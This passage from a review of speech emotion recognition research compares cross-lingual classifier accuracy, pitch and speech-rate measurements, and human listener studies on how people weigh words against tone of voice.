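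The same problem affects the English result. Geng and colleagues pooled IEMOCAP's male and female actors in this test, so differences between speakers could easily hide a rise of two or three semitones. The samples were also small, at only about 17 recordings per emotion and language, judging by the standard errors in the combined analysis of all three languages. The lack of a significant effect is therefore weak evidence that emotion leaves mean pitch unchanged in IEMOCAP, and even weaker evidence for English in general.

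Geng and colleagues did find a strong effect of emotion on mean pitch in a second English corpus, ZED (F = 25.1). ZED consists of YouTube clips from sources such as comedy shows, interviews with victims and sports commentary. Its sad and happy clips may therefore differ in setting and speaker as well as emotion, which could explain part of the effect.

In the combined analysis, angry and happy speech were well over four semitones higher in pitch than neutral speech. That analysis assumes an emotion changes pitch equally in every language, so it can't show whether the languages agree. In the separate measurements for each language, mean pitch was highest for happy speech in Chinese and for angry speech in German and English.

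Sad speech was slower by about 45 milliseconds per syllable or word in the combined analysis, but speech rate differed significantly between emotions only in Chinese. Geng and colleagues describe the 45 milliseconds as an increase in speech rate, but their measure rises as speech slows down. They also measured how much loudness varied within a sentence, so a speaker who shouted every syllable equally would not stand out on this measure.

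### Classifiers in a foreign language

Geng and colleagues then trained classifiers on Chinese and German wav2vec 2.0 encoders. Each cell of the next table shows the accuracy with a frozen encoder, followed by the best accuracy after light fine-tuning, which adds small sets of trainable weights to the encoder. Random guessing would give 25% accuracy.

| Language of encoder and emotion recordings | Tested on Chinese | Tested on German |
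|---|---|---|
| Both the same as the test | 91.4% → 93.9% | 98.9% → 97.9% |
| Both the other language | 52.2% → 58.5% | 62.8% → 70.7% |
| Encoder the other language, emotion recordings the same as the test | 84.2% → 87.5% | 98.5% → 98.9% |

A classifier trained only on Chinese speech identified up to 70.7% of the German emotions, so it must have used cues other than German words. However, this result is less informative about words than it seems. ESD uses fixed sentences, so learning Chinese emotional vocabulary would not have helped the classifier.

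Geng and colleagues suggest that accuracy fell across languages because encoders turn sound into linguistic information, such as the identity of words. The last row of the table casts some doubt on this, because the frozen Chinese encoder supported 98.5% accuracy on German once the output layer had trained on German recordings. Its vectors therefore contained the necessary information, and accuracy fell mainly because the relation between those vectors and the emotion labels did not transfer. The German test was unusually easy, though, because the training and test recordings came from the same actor.

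It would be more revealing to start from a corpus in which words do predict the emotion. Mi, Ma and Toda (2026), in *Learning Emotion-discriminative Representations for Zero-Shot Cross-lingual Speech Emotion Recognition*, included such a corpus, MELD. They fine-tuned a wav2vec 2.0 encoder for each source language and measured UA on four emotions in the others:

| Training corpus | German (EmoDB) | French (CaFE) | Chinese (ESD) |
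|---|---|---|---|
| English (MELD) | 52.2% | 45.8% | 58.4% |
| Chinese (ESD) | 85.4% | 72.9% | – |
| French (CaFE) | 73.9% | – | 50.1% |
| German (EmoDB) | – | 47.9% | 48.8% |

The classifier trained on MELD, which consists of English dialogue from *Friends*, transferred much worse to German and French than the one trained on the Chinese fixed sentences in ESD, although both had thousands of training recordings. The English classifier's dependence on English words could explain this, but so could the fact that MELD is noisier than the acted corpora, or the English encoder's earlier training on transcription, which can remove information about the voice from its upper layers. Training on the English part of ESD instead of MELD would help to separate these explanations.

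The target corpus matters too. Accuracy was 85.4% on EmoDB and 70.7% on PAVOQUE with the same Chinese encoder, the same kind of training corpus and the same light fine-tuning. Mi and colleagues used more Chinese training data and tested on only 38 German recordings, but the gap is still a reason not to treat either number as a measure of how difficult German is.

Mi and colleagues raised the average UA across nine language pairs from 59.5% to 73.2% by training on three additional languages, none of them the test language. They then reached 82.3% by also pulling together the vectors of recordings that express the same emotion in different languages and penalising vectors that reveal who is speaking. Training on the test language itself gave 91.9%. These changes favour cues that several languages share, and words are unlikely to be such cues.

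A classifier can also transfer between languages without any access to words. Saad, Mahmud and colleagues (2021), in *A Case Study on the Independence of Speech Emotion Recognition*, gave a support vector machine only the mean, median and standard deviation of pitch, plus intensity. They concluded that emotion recognition in Bangla and English is mostly independent of language, with exceptions for disgust and fear. But the same 11 people recorded the Bangla set and one of the two English sets, and it is unclear whether each person recorded every emotion. If some did not, the classifier could have used average pitch to recognize the speaker and infer the emotion from that.

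### Arousal and valence in Mandarin podcasts

Comparisons across languages are fairer when the corpora differ in little else. *How Language-Independent Are Emotional Attributes?* used MSP-Podcast, which is in English, and BIIC-Podcast, a Taiwanese Mandarin corpus that follows the same annotation protocol. The researchers trained a WavLM classifier on about 100 hours of English, adapted it with different amounts of Mandarin, and compared it with a classifier trained on 100 hours of Mandarin alone.

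Two hours of Mandarin were enough to match the Mandarin classifier on arousal, but matching it on valence took 20 hours. This fits the results with neutral synthetic speech, where a fine-tuned encoder used words to predict valence but hardly used them to predict arousal. What a classifier learned about the voice would then transfer quickly to Mandarin, but it would have to learn new words to predict valence.

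The classifier trained only on Mandarin complicates this explanation, because it also predicted valence much worse than arousal (a CCC of 0.27 versus 0.55). The researchers suspect that WavLM's mostly English pre-training is responsible. If so, the encoder may represent Mandarin words too poorly for any classifier to use them well, which would again suggest that words are important for predicting valence. This is still a guess, because it hasn't been tested with an encoder pre-trained on Mandarin.

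### Twelve listeners

Geng and colleagues also played 144 recordings, 48 per language, to six native Chinese speakers who knew no German and six native German speakers who knew no Chinese. All twelve spoke English well.

| Listeners | Chinese speech | German speech | English speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 79.5% | 73.3% | 63.5% |
| German | 82.6% | 91.7% | 73.6% |

The German listeners scored three points higher than the Chinese listeners at recognising emotions in Chinese, though with six people in each group this difference means little. The Germans clearly did not need the words, and the words gave native speakers no advantage because ESD's sentences do not reveal the emotion.

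Classifiers trained on the test language beat native listeners on both Chinese and German. They had trained on 1,600 labelled recordings from each corpus, including hundreds by the one German actor, while the listeners had no such practice. English was harder for both classifiers and listeners, perhaps because IEMOCAP's improvised recordings are more natural. The best classifier reached 67.7% on English, below the German listeners, but the experiment had no native English listeners for comparison.

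Geng and colleagues conclude that people identify emotion in a foreign language better than classifiers do. This is clearly true for Chinese speech, on which German listeners scored 82.6% and German-trained classifiers 58.5%. For German speech, the gap is small and may not exist. *Cross-Lingual Speech Emotion Recognition* (Han, Geng and colleagues, 2024), an earlier account of the same experiment, lists the results for each emotion, which average 77% for the Chinese-trained classifier and about 74% for the Chinese listeners.

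Their errors were similar as well. The Chinese listeners labelled 42% of the happy German recordings neutral, and the classifier labelled 51% of them neutral. The actor may have expressed happiness in a way that sounds neutral to people used to Chinese speech, or he may have been restrained. But the German-trained classifier labelled 48% of angry Chinese recordings happy, compared with 7% for the German listeners.

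Han and colleagues also tested speech in the Tianjin dialect of Chinese. The recordings contained questions, negations and expectations, which the researchers treated as approximations to emotions. Chinese listeners scored 67.5% and Germans 29.2%. The Germans may not have known how the dialect marks a question, so their low score doesn't show that foreigners cannot hear emotion in the dialect.

### Picking the most emotional part of a recording

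The same listeners marked the part of each recording that expressed the emotion most clearly. For 24 ZED clips, Geng and colleagues compared their choices with those of a WavLM model trained on emotional English speech. They scored both with the emotion diarization error rate:

error rate = (missed emotion + false alarms + overlaps + confusions) ÷ length of the recording

All the quantities are durations. If the reference label for anger runs from second 1 to second 3 of a four-second clip and a listener marks seconds 1.5 to 3.5, the listener misses half a second of anger and adds half a second of false alarm. The error is one second out of four, or 25%.

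| Emotion | Chinese listeners | German listeners | WavLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | 25.8% | 27.5% | 36.6% |
| Happy | 31.8% | 28.7% | 27.5% |
| Sad | 38.6% | 28.3% | 50.3% |
| Average | 32.1% | 28.2% | 38.2% |

The model did best on happy clips and worst on sad ones. With eight clips per emotion, one badly marked clip could change these figures considerably.

Geng and colleagues then measured the sound of the parts that listeners had marked in all three languages. The listeners' native language had no significant effect on any measure of loudness or pitch, so the two groups apparently chose similar stretches of sound. In German and English, the marked parts differed significantly from the rest in maximum intensity and maximum pitch. Length may explain part of this difference, since a longer stretch is more likely to contain the loudest or highest moment. The listeners' choices also don't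 show what they responded to, because a loud word may stand out for its meaning as well as its volume.

### Words against voice in human judgement

Psychologists have measured more directly how people weigh words and voice. The Test for Rating of Emotions in Speech (T-RES) combines sentences with angry, fearful, happy, sad and neutral wording with the same five tones of voice. Listeners hear, for example, "I got first place" in an angry voice and rate from 1 to 6 how far they agree that the speaker is angry. They rate the other emotions in separate blocks. They first judge the sentence as a whole, and in other parts of the test only the words or only the prosody.

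Ben-David, Gal-Rosenblum and colleagues (2019), in *Age-Related Differences in the Perception of Emotion in Spoken Language*, gave the Hebrew version to 40 younger adults (average age 25) and 40 older adults (average age 70). When judging whole sentences, the younger group gave an emotion an average rating of 4.25 if only the voice expressed it and 2.87 if only the words did. The older group slightly favoured the words, at 3.61 compared with 3.39 for the voice. Both groups gave the highest ratings when voice and words agreed.

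Neither group could fully ignore the words. When listeners had to rate only the anger in a voice that was not angry, they gave an average of 2.6 if the words were angry and 2.0 if they were not. The voice also affected ratings of the words. An earlier T-RES study of 80 young English speakers found the same preference for the voice and the same difficulty in ignoring either cue. *More Than Words* (Taitelbaum-Swead et al., 2022) counts more than 180 young listeners across several such studies.

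The T-RES probably favours the voice, because a professional actress recorded the Hebrew sentences and trained raters chose the best example of each tone. However, Ben-David and colleagues gave all the recordings the same average level, which removed overall loudness as a cue. Listeners could still use pitch and speech rate. *Age-Related Changes in the Perception of Emotions in Speech* reports that both differ clearly between emotions in the Hebrew recordings.

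Results from other experiments conflict on which cue dominates. *Neurocognitive Dynamics of Prosodic Salience over Semantics during Explicit and Implicit Processing* reports faster reactions and stronger brain responses to emotional prosody than to the emotional meaning of spoken words. *Semantics Outperforms Prosody in Emotional Speech Processing* (2024) reaches the opposite conclusion and attributes the conflicting findings to experimental settings and culture, citing studies in which Western listeners relied more on words and Asian listeners more on prosody. The young English speakers who took the T-RES do not fit that pattern, so the type of task may matter at least as much as culture.

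### Emotion in an unknown language

To remove the influence of the words, Shakuf, Ben-David and colleagues (2022), in *Processing emotional prosody in a foreign language*, gave the Hebrew T-RES to Germans who knew no Hebrew and the German version to Israelis who knew no German. For each emotion, they took the rating when the voice expressed it and subtracted the average rating when the voice did not, so a perfect score would be 5.

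| Sentences | Native listeners | Foreign listeners |
|---|---|---|
| Hebrew | 3.8 | 3.0 |
| German | 4.1 | 3.2 |

The foreign listeners identified all four emotions. They also heard similar secondary emotions, such as some fear in a sad voice. Emotional words had no significant effect on their ratings, which confirms that they judged by sound. Telling half the Germans that the language was Hebrew made no difference either.

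Native listeners probably did better than non-native listeners because they knew the prosody of their language. In most T-RES sentences, the words do not express the emotion in the voice, so understanding them should hinder native listeners, if it affects them at all. A classifier that never used words may likewise lose accuracy in a foreign language because the prosody is unfamiliar.

Shakuf and colleagues review many earlier experiments in which people recognised emotions in unfamiliar languages better than chance. In one, Dutch, Taiwanese and Japanese listeners heard a Dutch phrase meaning "two months pregnant" in nine emotions. Most of these experiments used actors, but one used Hebrew recordings from psychotherapy sessions. In that experiment, Germans judged as positive some utterances that Hebrew speakers judged as negative, and vice versa. The two groups agreed better on how activated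 and dominant the speakers sounded. This is consistent with valence in natural speech depending heavily on the words, which only the Hebrew speakers could understand.

### Human listeners as a standard for classifiers

Listeners who don't know a language can show whether a vocal cue is audible. If they recognise anger in a recording and a classifier does not, the voice contains enough information to identify the anger, and the classifier failed to use it. EMIS included human listeners for this reason.

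A classifier need not weigh words and voice as people do. Younger and older adults weigh them differently, and neither group is obviously right. The best weighting also depends on the recordings and the program's purpose. A professional actress provides a much clearer vocal cue than a tired caller on a bad line. A program described as measuring tone of voice should ignore the words, even though people can't, but the words are useful for estimating whether a customer is satisfied.

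Most classifiers are nevertheless trained on labels that reflect how people weigh words and voice. If a corpus's annotators heard both, a classifier that predicts their labels accurately will tend to reproduce their balance between the two. Judging by the T-RES results, older annotators might rely more on the words when labeling the same recordings, and a classifier trained on their labels could learn to do the same.
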